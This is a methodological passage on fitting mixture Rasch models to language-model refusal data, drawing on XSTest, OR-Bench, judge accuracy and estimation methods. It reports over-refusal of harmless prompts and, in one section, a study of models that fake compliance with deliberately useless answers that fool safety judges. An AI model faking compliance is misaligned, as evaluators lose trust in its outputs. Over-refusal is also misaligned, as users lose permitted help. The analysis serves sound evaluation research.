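XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 harmless prompts for each of ten types, such as figures of speech, definitions and violence in video games. They then made the smallest edit that would turn each into a harmful request, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". For discrimination and privacy, each harmful prompt is paired with two harmless ones.

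Both prompts in each of these pairs use alarming vocabulary, but only one is harmful, so the pairs supply two of the four kinds of prompt. In the formula, the log-odds are θ + a for the harmless prompts and θ + a + b for the harmful ones. Subtracting one from the other gives b, the weight of harm, but a and θ can't be estimated separately. XSTest alone therefore can't distinguish a wording-based respondent from a blanket refuser. It can also fail to measure b. Llama 2 at least partly refused all 200 harmful prompts, with or without its system prompt, and when a respondent refuses everything in one half, we can conclude only that b is large.

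Some of the ten types of harmless prompt have little to do with alarming words. One type asks for the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 harmless prompts, and 13 of those were of this type. These refusals look more like a response to the topic than to particular words, so an analyst should keep the ten types separate.

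The response matrix that Röttger and colleagues released covers 450 prompts, but its five rows, from three language models, are too few for finding classes. Testing newer models on the same prompts may not help much, since *OR-Bench* reports that Llama 3 70B already answers nearly all of the harmless prompts properly.

*OR-Bench* contains about 80,000 harmless prompts on ten topics and 600 harmful ones. A language model wrote harmful requests and then turned each into five harmless ones that other models might still refuse. Three other models voted on which results were safe. Prompts from the same original request resemble one another, so a respondent that refuses one for an unusual reason will probably refuse the others too. This violates the Rasch assumption that answers are independent once a respondent's strictness is known. Using only one prompt from each group of five avoids the problem.

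OR-Bench-Hard, the set of difficult prompts mentioned above, needs more careful interpretation. It contains about 1,300 harmless prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. *OR-Bench* acknowledges that this selection inflates refusal rates. The selection may also distort the threshold profiles. If the selecting models mostly reacted to particular words, prompts that other models over-refuse for different reasons were less likely to enter the set.

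Some harmful prompts are also mislabeled as safe, so a harm-based respondent that correctly refuses them will seem to be over-refusing. *OR-Bench* estimates that at most 1.8% of the 80,000 accepted prompts, or about 1,440, are actually harmful. Models are more likely to refuse these, so the share in OR-Bench-Hard is probably higher.

Many OR-Bench prompts sound suspicious without using alarming words. One example is a request for "legitimate ways to protect my assets from being discovered". Anyone building a crossed prompt set should therefore have people rate each prompt's wording and harm separately instead of relying on the benchmark's label.

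Neither benchmark deliberately covers the two kinds of plainly worded prompt, harmful and harmless. Harmless ones are easy to find among everyday requests, but nearly every respondent answers them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed all items on which their models did not differ, which is sensible because such items have no finite threshold. But a crossed prompt set needs some everyday requests to distinguish a blanket refuser from a wording-based one.

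Harmful requests in plain words are scarcer. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that safety datasets overuse alarming cues, and its own collection of harmful requests without such cues is a possible source. These requests use ordinary vocabulary, and the harm lies in their purpose or consequences. That harm should still be apparent from the text, because if a careful reader can't tell what the user intends, answering the request doesn't show that a model ignores harm.

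An analyst can also start from harmful requests and create harmless counterparts, as Xue and colleagues did for their refusal triggers. They kept a counterpart only if GPT-4o responded to it affirmatively. This check removes counterparts that are still harmful, but it also removes every harmless prompt that GPT-4o refuses. On the remaining prompts, GPT-4o will look better at recognizing harm than it is, and closely related models may too.

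### What a 1 stands for

Even a good prompt set can hide the strategies if the scores don't mean the same thing in every column. The next table scores four invented respondents in two ways, once with 1 meaning "refused" and once with 1 meaning "correct" (the response that a safety benchmark rewards). The first two respondents give equal weight to wording and harm and differ only in strictness.

| Respondent | Refuses harmless, alarming | Refuses harmful, plain | Correct on harmless, alarming | Correct on harmful, plain |
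|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Lenient | 20% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Wording-based | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Harm-based | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When a 1 means "refused", the strict and lenient respondents differ only in their totals, while the wording-based and harm-based respondents have equal totals and opposite threshold profiles. The pattern reverses when a 1 means "correct", so that the strict and lenient respondents have equal totals and opposite profiles, and the other two differ only in their totals. A mixture Rasch model fitted to the correctness scores would tend to separate strict AI models from lenient ones, and harm-based refusal would appear as greater skill.

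The reversal happens because exchanging 0 and 1 changes the log-odds from θ − δ to δ − θ. If the analyst does this only for harmless prompts, strictness raises the score in some columns and lowers it in others. Exchanging 0 and 1 in every column causes no problem, because it only changes the sign of every threshold and strictness value.

Mistakes are likely when someone combines datasets. Stanford AIMS Lab scores a harmful response as 1 and a safe one as 0, so its page labels safe refusals "incorrect" and ranks ChatGLM2, the model with the most harmful replies, first by "accuracy". Joining these columns to others where 1 means refusal would cause the problem shown in the table.

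Reversing the scores wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a safe reply is not always a refusal. When a user asked how to avoid a conviction after driving under the influence, GPT-4 said it could not condone breaking the law, then listed steps such as hiring a lawyer. This reply counts as safe in the dataset, although it gives the user advice.

### Partial answers

Whether a partial refusal counts as 0 or 1 can change the order of the thresholds. With its system prompt, Llama 2 responded to two of Röttger and colleagues' harmless prompt types as follows:

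| Prompt type | Full refusals | Partial refusals | Refusal rate if partial = 0 | Refusal rate if partial = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures of speech | 12% | 68% | 12% | 80% |
| Definitions | 40% | 16% | 40% | 56% |

Llama 2 refuses definitions more readily than figures of speech if partial refusals count as 0, but less readily if they count as 1. In many of the partial refusals, the model misread the prompt and then corrected itself. When asked about killing time at an airport, it objected to harmful activities before suggesting ways to pass the time. Such a reply is good evidence that the model was reacting to words, and scoring it 0 hides that evidence. An analyst can fit the statistical model under both scoring rules and check whether the same respondents are grouped together both times.

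### How judges can create a class

People can read a few hundred replies but not the tens of thousands in a large matrix, so most studies rely on string matching or on another language model as the judge. Röttger and colleagues compared both with human labels:

| Respondent and prompts | Human labels: full + partial refusal | String matching | GPT-4 as judge: full + partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
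| Llama 2 with system prompt, harmless | 38% + 21.6% | 48.4% | 30.4% + 5.6% |
| Mistral with safety prompt, harmless | 9.6% + 9.2% | 15.2% | 9.2% + 0.4% |
| GPT-4, harmless | 6.4% + 2% | 13.2% | 6.4% + 0% |
| Llama 2 with system prompt, harmful | 99.5% + 0.5% | 98% | 85% + 0% |
| Mistral with safety prompt, harmful | 87.5% + 9% | 67% | 67.5% + 1% |
| GPT-4, harmful | 97.5% + 2% | 96% | 88% + 0% |

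String matching and GPT-4 as judge both ranked the models in roughly the right order, but their errors depended on the model and the kind of prompt. String matching underestimated Mistral's rate of full refusals on harmful prompts by about 20 percentage points, and the other two models' rates by less than 2. On harmless prompts it counted too many refusals by GPT-4, partly because replies such as "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" begin like refusals. GPT-4 as judge missed most partial refusals. *OR-Bench* found smaller errors in overall rates, with string matching and GPT-4 differing by 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another.

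A judge's error distorts a respondent's threshold profile when it affects some prompts more than others. Suppose a developer's models refuse 80% of medical prompts and 80% of legal prompts, but half of the medical refusals advise the user to see a doctor, and the judge counts these as compliance. The recorded refusal rate for medical prompts is then 40%, so the threshold for medical prompts seems to be 1.8 logits higher than the threshold for legal prompts, although the models refuse both equally often. The judge makes the same error with every model trained to reply this way, so a mixture model may put these models in a separate class.

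Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found that model raters can make item-specific errors of this kind. They asked nine language models to rate the hatefulness of social media comments using a survey made for people. Their extended Rasch model includes a term for each rater's severity. The language models differed from human raters in overall severity and on particular survey questions. For example, they applied a much higher standard before agreeing that a comment was violent or dehumanizing. They also agreed well with one another on the violence question even though they did not use its answer categories in a consistent order, so two judges that agree may share a mistake.

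A judge might also score its developer's own models differently. One of the two judges in Stewart and colleagues' data was GPT-4o, and one of the groups they compared consisted of OpenAI models. They acknowledge that any bias in the judges carries over to their scores. Ruling this out by hand requires checking enough replies from each developer to each kind of prompt, rather than just a random sample, because an error confined to one combination can look small when averaged over all replies.

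Sometimes the judge gives no score. GPT-4 refused to classify 11 of the replies from a Mistral model without safety instructions because they were so harmful. Röttger and colleagues counted these replies as compliance. Leaving them out would remove evidence that this model was the least cautious respondent.

### Wrong answers that look like compliance

Even an accurate reader may be unable to tell whether a model has helped. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer harmful requests with replies that sound harmful but are deliberately wrong or useless. Every tested judge that relied on the reply's text mistook such replies for real compliance. Measuring the models' internal activations revealed the deception, but outsiders can't access the activations of most commercial models.

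This error is a particular problem for a study of refusal strategies because it mainly affects harmful prompts. A model that recognizes harm and responds with useless instructions gets a 0, the same score as a model that willingly helps. If it also refuses some harmless prompts that contain alarming words, its row in the data will look like that of a model that refuses based on wording.

The study offered more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking, with examples of each. The tendency to fake varied widely, even between models of the same family, and the study found no clear cause. The rates may be higher than in ordinary use, where nobody suggests faking. Still, it is safer to interpret a 0 on a harmful prompt as "did not openly refuse" than as "helped".

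### How repeatable the scores are

If the same model gives different answers to the same prompts on another day, some of the differences between rows are noise. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers more than once from the same endpoints (the online addresses through which users reach a model). On Do-Not-Answer, where a classifier judged the replies, the median endpoint gave inconsistent results on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, where answers were judged by their similarity to reference answers, the median was 25%.

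If each score independently has probability p of differing from its usual value, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The two medians then correspond to p of about 1.4% and 15%. The second figure shows how unreliable scores can become when a judge applies a cutoff to a continuous measure, since a small change in wording may move an answer across the cutoff. It doesn't estimate how unstable refusals are, because TruthfulQA tests truthfulness. The two benchmarks also contain different prompts, which may contribute to the gap.

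A low average rate of disagreement between runs can also hide unstable prompts. If a respondent's answers are fixed on 95% of the prompts and random on the rest, two runs will disagree on only 2.5% of prompts. The random 5% may well be the borderline prompts on which two strategies would differ.

The model behind an endpoint can also change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found one endpoint whose answers to 33.6% of TruthfulQA items disagreed with its answers from two months earlier, compared with the 2.0% expected from that endpoint's ordinary variation. A matrix collected over several months may therefore combine answers from two models in one row.

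### Repeated answers and single answers

Most safety studies collect one answer per prompt at temperature zero, where a model picks the most likely word at each step. This reduces randomness but doesn't always remove it; Röttger and colleagues got slightly different answers from GPT-4 at that setting. The bigger drawback is that one answer isn't enough to estimate how often a model refuses. At temperature zero, a model that would normally refuse a prompt 60% of the time and one that would refuse it 95% of the time will usually both refuse and be scored 1. With ten answers sampled at a normal temperature, they would average 6 and 9.5 refusals.

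*OR-Bench* found that temperature had little effect on the overall refusal rate. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the rate fell from 96.2% to 95.5% for Claude 3 Haiku and from 87.4% to 85.5% for a small Llama 2 model. But a model with a stable overall rate could still refuse different prompts each time.

If a model answers the same prompt ten times, the analyst should record the number of refusals out of ten as a single entry for that model and prompt. Entering the answers as ten rows would treat one model as ten respondents that agree almost perfectly. Repetition makes the estimates of a model's own refusal probabilities more precise but adds no evidence about how common its strategy is among other models.

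### Which rows are independent

The same caution applies to closely related models. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and several from other developers are modified versions of Meta's Llama. Two catalog entries gave different results on 8.0% to 9.4% of items, less than either entry's own results varied across repeated runs (10.0% to 10.2%), so they were probably the same model under two names. Among the 41 pairs that a short test could not separate, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from one company.

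Related rows contain less information than the same number of unrelated rows. Suppose 100 rows come from ten families of ten models, and any two models in a family correlate at 0.5. An average over the 100 rows is then only as precise as an average over about 18 unrelated models, since 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18.

AI models from the same family do not always behave alike, so dropping all but one would waste information. *OR-Bench* tested three releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo on its difficult harmless prompts, and refusals fell from 57% to 38% and then to 13%. A reasonable compromise is to fit the mixture model to one member of each family, then use it to assign the other members to classes.

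The same question applies to system prompts, since one model can fill several rows of the data under different instructions. In *OR-Bench*, telling the latest GPT-3.5 Turbo to be helpful and safe raised its refusal rate from 62% to about 97% on harmful prompts, and from 13% to about 68% on difficult harmless ones. These increases are similar in logits, at roughly 3.0 and 2.7, so the instruction seems mainly to have made the model stricter without changing its strategy.

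Other instructions seem to change which requests a model refuses. Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, gave three open models system prompts that assigned them a role or personality, such as being blunt. For Llama-3.2-3B, a trait changed the refusal rate on harmful requests by 6.4 percentage points on average but reversed 12.4% of decisions. This means about 9.4% of decisions moved in the trait's main direction and 3.0% moved against it. If the model always made the same decision for the same prompt and traits affected only its strictness, no decision would move against the main direction. The 3.0% therefore reflects either random variation or a change in the threshold profile, and sampling several answers to each prompt could show which.

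A first comparison of models is simplest with the same system prompt, or none, for every row. Including several set-ups of one model can show whether its class depends on its instructions, but those set-ups still count as one model in estimates of how common each strategy is.

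## Fitting the model, step by step

If the classes in a mixture Rasch model were known, an analyst could fit an ordinary Rasch model to each one. But working out which class each respondent probably belongs to requires the thresholds, which are also unknown at the start. Rost therefore used the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which starts with a guess about both the classes and the thresholds and improves each in turn.

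### Rost's algorithm

For a chosen number of classes, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw random starting values for the thresholds, the class sizes and the score distributions (the share of each class with each total number of refusals).
2. For every pattern of answers in the data, calculate the probability that a respondent with this pattern belongs to each class.
3. Divide the respondents with each pattern among the classes in these proportions.
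4. Re-estimate the thresholds, class sizes and score distributions from the divided counts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the data under the current estimates, barely changes. Rost stopped at an accuracy of 0.0001.

Step 2 applies Bayes' rule to Rost's equations:

P(g | x) = π_g P(r | g) P(x | r, g) / Σ_h π_h P(r | h) P(x | r, h).

The numerator is the contribution of class g to the probability of pattern x, and the denominator adds up the contributions of all classes.

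The counts in step 3 are usually not whole numbers. If ten respondents share a pattern and the membership probability is 0.88, the algorithm counts 8.8 of them in one class and 1.2 in the other.

In step 4, the algorithm calculates the new class sizes and score distributions directly, as shares of the divided counts, but it has to search for the thresholds. For each class, it looks for thresholds that make the expected number of refusals of each prompt, given the members' totals, equal the number in the divided counts. Rost corrected the thresholds only once per round because the next round would correct them again.

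### One step with four prompts

In the four-prompt example, the thresholds are −2, −1, +1 and +2 in the wording-based class and −2, +1, −1 and +2 in the harm-based class. A respondent with two refusals has one of six patterns:

| Prompts refused | Probability in the wording-based class | Probability in the harm-based class | Probability of being wording-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarming ones | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
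| Both harmful ones | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Harmful, alarming and harmless, plain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Harmless, alarming and harmful, plain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Both harmless ones | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| Both plain ones | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.12 |

The 0.80 in the first row is calculated by adding the thresholds of the two refused prompts, −2 and −1, reversing the sign, and exponentiating, which gives e³, or about 20.1. The values for all six patterns, calculated the same way, add up to 25.2, and 20.1 / 25.2 is 0.80. The last column assumes that the classes are equally large and have the same score distribution, so the membership probability is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.11), or 0.88.

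Strictness cancels out here, as in the ordinary Rasch model. For wording-based respondents, the 0.80 comes from 0.415 / 0.521 at strictness 0 and from 0.126 / 0.158 at strictness 2. The algorithm can therefore compare patterns without using each respondent's strictness.

With 40 prompts, there are about 138 billion ways to refuse 20 of them, far too many to list. Rost used a shortcut called the summation algorithm, which adds one prompt at a time. Every pattern with r refusals among the first i prompts either includes a refusal of prompt i or doesn't, so its sum follows from two sums for the first i − 1 prompts:

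γ_r(i) = γ_r(i − 1) + exp(−δᵢ) γ_{r−1}(i − 1).

This replaces billions of terms with fewer than a thousand short calculations per class.

### Several rounds

A slightly larger example shows how the estimates improve. Take three harmless prompts with alarming words and three harmful prompts in plain words, and suppose that 100 respondents each refuse exactly three of the six:

| Alarming prompts refused | Plain prompts refused | Respondents |
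|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 21 |
| 2 | 1 | 29 |
| 1 | 2 | 29 |
| 0 | 3 | 21 |

We would expect these numbers from two equally large classes in which the two kinds of prompt are 2 logits apart, in opposite directions. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that prompts of the same kind share a threshold and that the two classes are mirror images, so the algorithm only has to estimate the size of the gap.

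Suppose it starts with a gap of 1 logit. Respondents in the four rows of the table then have probabilities of 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05 of being wording-based. Dividing the respondents accordingly puts 20.0, 21.2, 7.8 and 1.0 of them in the wording-based class, whose members refuse 2.20 alarming prompts on average. With a gap of 1 logit the model expects only 1.94, and a gap of 1.63 gives the right average. This becomes the estimate for the next round:

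| | Gap in logits | Log-likelihood | Probability that a respondent with two alarming refusals and one plain one is wording-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | −151.6 | 0.73 |
| After round 1 | 1.63 | −139.4 | 0.84 |
| After round 2 | 1.91 | −137.5 | 0.87 |
| After round 3 | 1.98 | −137.3 | 0.88 |

Real data take longer, since many more numbers have to settle at once.

### Bad starts and swapped labels

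The result can depend on the starting values. If the algorithm starts with a gap of 0 in this example, the two classes are identical, so every respondent has a 0.5 probability of being in either class. Each class then averages 1.5 alarming refusals, which again gives a gap of 0. The algorithm stops at once with a log-likelihood of −172.1, much worse than the −137.3 it could have reached.

Random starting values avoid this trap, but larger problems also have local maxima, solutions that fit better than all similar ones without being the best overall. Wallin and Huang advise analysts to start from many different values and check whether the log-likelihood, class sizes and membership probabilities are stable.

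If a two-class model fits worse than a one-class model, that is another sign that the search for the best-fitting parameters failed, as was the poor fit of the two-parameter model in Stewart and colleagues' comparison. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had the same problem on several safety benchmarks, where adding a parameter for every item made the model fit worse.

Starting with a gap of −1 leads to −2 instead of +2. The fit is exactly as good, but the class the analyst had called wording-based is now harm-based, which is known as label switching. This isn't a problem in a single fit, because the analyst names the classes afterwards from their threshold profiles. When comparing several fits, the analyst first has to match up the classes.

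### Respondents that refuse everything or nothing

Step 2 cannot classify respondents that refuse every prompt or none, so Rost left them out of the estimation. This doesn't affect the threshold estimates, because their responses contain no information about which prompts are harder to refuse.

The remedy for refusal data is a prompt set in which nearly every respondent refuses at least one prompt and answers at least one. Everyday requests help, because even a strict model usually answers them. A refusal total just below the maximum is still weak evidence of class membership. In both classes of the four-prompt example, 70% of respondents with three refusals answered only the harmless, plain prompt. These respondents count towards the estimates, but their membership probabilities stay at 50%.

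### Rost's simulations

Rost tested the algorithm on three artificial datasets, each with 1,800 respondents and 10 items. In every group except one, described below, the respondents were split evenly among four ability levels, from −2.7 to +2.7.

In the first dataset, all respondents followed the same Rasch model, and the one-class fit recovered the item difficulties almost exactly. When Rost asked for more classes, the algorithm still produced them. With three classes, they contained 24%, 27% and 41% of the respondents. But the difficulties had nearly the same order in each class, apart from swaps between neighboring items, and a few estimates became extreme because they were fitted to unusual response patterns.

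The second dataset combined two groups of equal size, with the items in exactly opposite orders of difficulty. In the pooled data, between 879 and 922 of the 1,800 respondents solved each item, so a one-class model gave all ten items nearly the same difficulty. From random starting values, the algorithm recovered both sets of difficulties in 50 rounds. It estimated the class sizes as 45.3% and 45.7%. The other 9% of respondents had solved all ten items or none.

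In the third dataset, a third of the respondents were "guessers", who all had the same ability and found all items about equally difficult. The rest belonged to the two groups with reversed orders of item difficulty, one twice as large as the other. A three-class fit recovered all three groups, with estimated sizes of 39%, 20% and 35%. A two-class fit spread the guessers over the other two groups and distorted the smaller group more than the larger one. If the analyst fits only a wording-based and a harm-based class, blanket refusers could blur both profiles in the same way.

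These results show that the algorithm works when respondents are plentiful. With two classes and 10 items, Rost's model has 37 parameters, and he had about 49 respondents per parameter. A matrix with 81 language models and 40 prompts has about half a respondent per parameter.

### Other ways to deal with strictness

Rost's method is a form of conditional maximum likelihood, because it uses the probability of a pattern given its total. It requires the total to be a sufficient statistic, so it doesn't extend to the two-parameter model.

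Joint maximum likelihood estimates each respondent's strictness together with the thresholds. This seems simpler, but Frick, Strobl and colleagues (2011) warn in *Flexible Rasch mixture models with package psychomix* that it is inconsistent, meaning that its error doesn't disappear as the number of respondents grows. For example, with the earlier two prompts at −1 and +1, 88% of the respondents that refuse exactly one prompt refuse the first. Joint estimation places all of these respondents halfway between the two thresholds. To match the 88%, each estimated threshold must then be 2 logits from that midpoint, which makes the estimated gap 4 logits instead of the true 2.

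The exaggeration shrinks as the number of prompts grows, to roughly 1% with 100 prompts. Language models can answer thousands of prompts, so joint estimation is less of a problem for them than for people. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses a version of this method for a single two-parameter scale.

Marginal maximum likelihood assumes a shape for the distribution of strictness in each class, usually a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. It then averages the probability of each pattern over that distribution. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) takes this approach for survey answers with ordered categories. It fixes the mean at 0 and the variance at 1 in one reference class and estimates them in the others. The EM algorithm still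 works, with the averaged probability replacing Rost's P(r | g) P(x | r, g).

This method also works for two-parameter models, and it has far fewer parameters than Rost's. It even assigns a membership probability to a respondent that refuses everything. If one class is stricter on average, the method will probably place such a respondent there. But that placement comes entirely from the assumed distributions, since the respondent's answers contain no evidence of what it reacts to.

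Bayesian estimation gives every parameter a prior distribution, which describes the values that were plausible before the analyst saw the data. A sampling program then draws thousands of plausible sets of values. It typically draws each respondent's class, then each respondent's strictness, then each class's thresholds, and repeats the cycle. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each estimate is, which is useful when there are few respondents.

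Label switching is a bigger problem here because it can happen in the middle of a run. If the classes in the four-prompt example swap labels halfway through, the harmless, alarming prompt has a threshold of −1 in half the draws and +1 in the other half under each label. Averaging all the draws then gives both classes thresholds of −2, 0, 0 and +2, which match neither class. Requiring the first class to react more strongly to wording than the second prevents this, provided the classes differ in that respect.

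### Software

The R package psychomix, which Frick and colleagues introduced, fits Rost's model with the function raschmix(). The user supplies the number of classes and a matrix of zeros and ones. By default, the program tries three random starts and keeps the best. Refusal data warrant many more starts, since a matrix with fewer than 200 rows provides little information for each fit. Another R package, mRm, is faster but fits only Rost's original version, and psychomix can use its results as starting values.

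psychomix can also use known characteristics of the respondents to predict their class. For language models, these could be the developer or the presence of a separate safety filter. The thresholds still depend only on the class, but the membership probabilities start from different values for different developers. This helps if strategy is associated with developer. It would then be circular, however, to cite the agreement between classes and developers as independent support for the classes.

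*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (Zeileis, 2024) applies the package to a 13-question mathematics exam at the University of Innsbruck. For one of the two exam groups, a two-class model converged after 73 iterations. It assigned 235 students to a class for which the questions differed clearly in difficulty, and 73 to a class for which nearly all questions were about equally difficult.

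Zeileis had also divided the same students with a Rasch tree, a method that splits respondents by known characteristics wherever the item difficulties differ. The tree separated students with low and high scores in earlier online tests and found profiles similar to those from the mixture model. The mixture model had found its profiles without using those scores, but Zeileis judged the tree better at identifying the subgroups because it could use the scores. Similarly, a tree may need fewer respondents than a mixture model if the analyst knows how each language model was trained.

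### Few models and many prompts

The main obstacle with refusal data is the small number of respondents, which here are AI models. In simulations with 100 items and between 25 and 1,000 respondents, Takayama and Shimizu found that the uncertainty of the item estimates is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many models. Adding prompts makes the estimate of each model's strictness more precise, but not the estimates of the thresholds.

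A rough calculation shows what this means for a mixture model. If a class has n members, the standard error of one threshold is about

1 / √(n × P(1 − P)),

where P(1 − P) is averaged over the members. With 40 members and an average of 0.2, it is 0.35 logits. The difference between two such classes on one prompt then has a standard error of 0.5, so a true difference of 2 logits would stand out but a difference of half a logit would not. This assumes that the analyst knows who belongs to which class and that the models are unrelated, so the real errors are larger.

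Asking the same model again doesn't create a new respondent, but Takayama and Shimizu show that more informative answers can improve the item estimates. They compared right-or-wrong answers with the probability that a language model assigns to the correct option in a multiple-choice test. Their simulation started with 100 respondents who gave right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 respondents with probabilities improved the estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. The size of the benefit depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and the simulation assumed that noise level. For refusals, the closest equivalent to these probabilities is the share of refusals among many sampled replies.

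Fewer parameters help more. For two classes and 40 prompts, the options compare as follows:

| Model | Thresholds | Strictness | Class size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rost's model | 78 | 78 | 1 | 157 |
| Separate thresholds, normal strictness | 78 | 4 | 1 | 83 |
| Saltus with four kinds of prompt, normal strictness | 42 | 4 | 1 | 47 |
| Weights for wording and harm, normal strictness | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

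For Rost's model, the parameter count in the second column includes the shares of respondents with each total score. With 81 language models as respondents, the smallest statistical model has nine respondents per parameter.

### A model with nine parameters

Within each class, the smallest model is a linear logistic test model, a Rasch model in which known features of an item determine its difficulty. Mislevy and Verhelst cite Gerhard Fischer's use of such a model for a calculus test, where a problem's difficulty depended on how often it required each of seven rules of differentiation.

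For refusals, the features are alarming wording (W) and harm (H), coded 0 or 1 as before. In class g, the log-odds that a respondent refuses prompt i are

θ + a_g Wᵢ + b_g Hᵢ,

and strictness θ follows a normal distribution with mean μ_g and standard deviation σ_g. Each class thus has four parameters, a_g, b_g, μ_g and σ_g. With two classes, the size of the first class is the ninth. The probability of a row of answers is

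P(x) = Σ_g π_g ∫ Πᵢ P(xᵢ | θ, g) f_g(θ) dθ,

where f_g is the normal distribution of strictness in class g. The classes in the four-prompt example, with their weights of 3 and 1, already fit this form. Only the zero point has moved. It is now the threshold of the harmless, plain prompts, so a strictness of 0 in the earlier example is −2 here.

Under this model, a row of 40 answers contains only three relevant numbers: the total number of refusals, the number on prompts with alarming words, and the number on harmful prompts. Suppose the set has ten prompts of each kind, and the two classes are equally large and have the same distribution of strictness. With the weights above, the log-odds that a respondent is wording-based are then

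2 × (refusals of harmless, alarming prompts − refusals of harmful, plain prompts).

A respondent that refuses seven of the first kind and five of the second has log-odds of 4 of being wording-based, or a probability of 98%. The weights are fairly precise. If each class has 40 members and P(1 − P) averages 0.2 as before, each weight is estimated from 1,600 answers and has a standard error of about 0.11.

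This precision depends on strong assumptions. All prompts of one kind must have the same threshold within a class, although "kill" and a sexual slur are unlikely to have the same effect. If one respondent happens to over-refuse two prompts about medicine, that may count as strong evidence of a strategy under the model. The model could use people's ratings of how alarming and how harmful each prompt is instead of zeros and ones, which would relax the equal-threshold assumption without adding parameters. The Saltus version in the table goes further by giving every prompt its own threshold.

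Repeated answers greatly increase this false confidence. If a model answers each of the four prompts ten times and always refuses only the two alarming ones, the log-odds that it is wording-based rise from 2 to 20, or about 485 million to one. This calculation assumes that the ten answers to each prompt are independent, which is true only if nothing about that particular prompt affects that particular model. Adding a random term for each pair of prompt and model allows for such effects.

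An additional term for prompts with both features would let alarming words have a different effect on harmful requests than on harmless ones, but it would add one parameter per class.

A more basic assumption is that all members of a class share exactly the same weights for wording and harm. The obvious alternative is a model with no classes, in which θ, a and b vary continuously among respondents. If the three follow a joint normal distribution, this model has nine parameters (three means, three variances and three covariances), the same number as the class model. The two can therefore be compared on equal terms, which isn't true of Rost's model because it has many more parameters.

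Setting the threshold of harmless, plain prompts to zero in each class does not guarantee that the classes share a common scale, and neither does Rost's zero-sum rule. If members of one class are more likely to refuse ordinary requests, the fitted model will give them higher strictness estimates.

After estimating the parameters, the analyst can calculate two strictness values for each respondent, one for each possible class. In Mislevy and Verhelst's mental rotation example, the person who fails only the first item has an estimated ability of 0.32 if they rotate the object and 0.50 if they compare features. When a respondent's class is uncertain, reporting both values is more honest than reporting only the value for the more likely class.

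raschmix() estimates a separate threshold for every prompt, so it can't fit this model as it stands. The analyst has to write the formula in a general statistical program such as Stan, which handles the Bayesian version.

### Penalties on differences between classes

An analyst who doesn't want to specify the relevant features in advance can let the thresholds vary between classes but discourage differences. Wallin and Huang describe a method that penalizes the log-likelihood in proportion to the sum of the absolute differences. This shrinks small differences to exactly zero, so only prompts with strong evidence of a difference keep separate thresholds.

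When most prompts are of one kind, the penalty can attribute the differences between classes to the wrong prompts. Suppose 60% of the prompts are harmless with alarming words, and their thresholds are 2 logits higher in the harm-based class. The penalty is smallest if the model treats that class as 2 logits more lenient overall, with thresholds unchanged for these prompts and at least 2 logits lower for all the others. This fits the answers equally well, but the analyst would conclude that the classes agree on the prompts that best separate them. The four-prompt example avoids this problem because it has equal numbers of each kind of prompt, with differences of 0, +2, −2 and 0.

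### Priors for small samples

Priors also help when a small sample would produce extreme estimates. If none of the ten members of a class refuses a prompt, the maximum likelihood estimate of the prompt's threshold is infinite, because a higher threshold always fits a little better. Suppose all ten have strictness 0 and the analyst adds a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The most plausible threshold is then about 2.65, which corresponds to a refusal rate of 7%. The prior matters less as evidence accumulates, so with 100 members and still no refusals, the threshold rises to about 4.5, or a rate of 1%.

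The same thing happens to sharpness. When a prompt divides the respondents perfectly, so that all the stricter ones refuse and all the more lenient ones answer, a steeper curve always fits better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that fits without priors were usually unstable for this reason. They added a log-normal prior for sharpness, which keeps it positive and makes very high values unlikely, and a normal prior for the item intercept, which together with sharpness determines the threshold.

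To test the effect, they divided the AI models randomly into halves and fitted a two-parameter model to each. They picked the 25 items that looked sharpest in one half and checked how sharp the same items were in the other:

| Benchmark | Sharpness retained without priors | Sharpness retained with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Each figure is an average over ten random divisions. Without priors, most of the apparent sharpness of the selected items was due to chance. With priors, about a quarter to a third of it still disappeared in new models. An analyst who selects prompts because they seem to separate two classes should expect a similar loss, and should check the prompts on models that were not used to choose them.

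The same study gives a reason to prefer equal sharpness within classes when respondents are scarce, although the data clearly reject it. The Akaike information criterion favored separate sharpness values on all eight benchmarks. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each parameter more heavily, favored the Rasch model on seven of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the two-parameter model's many extra parameters and still use that model. But they estimated one set of sharpness values from about 170 AI models, whereas a mixture model would have to estimate a set for each class from only a fraction of that many. A compromise is to estimate one sharpness value per prompt, with a prior, and use it in every class.

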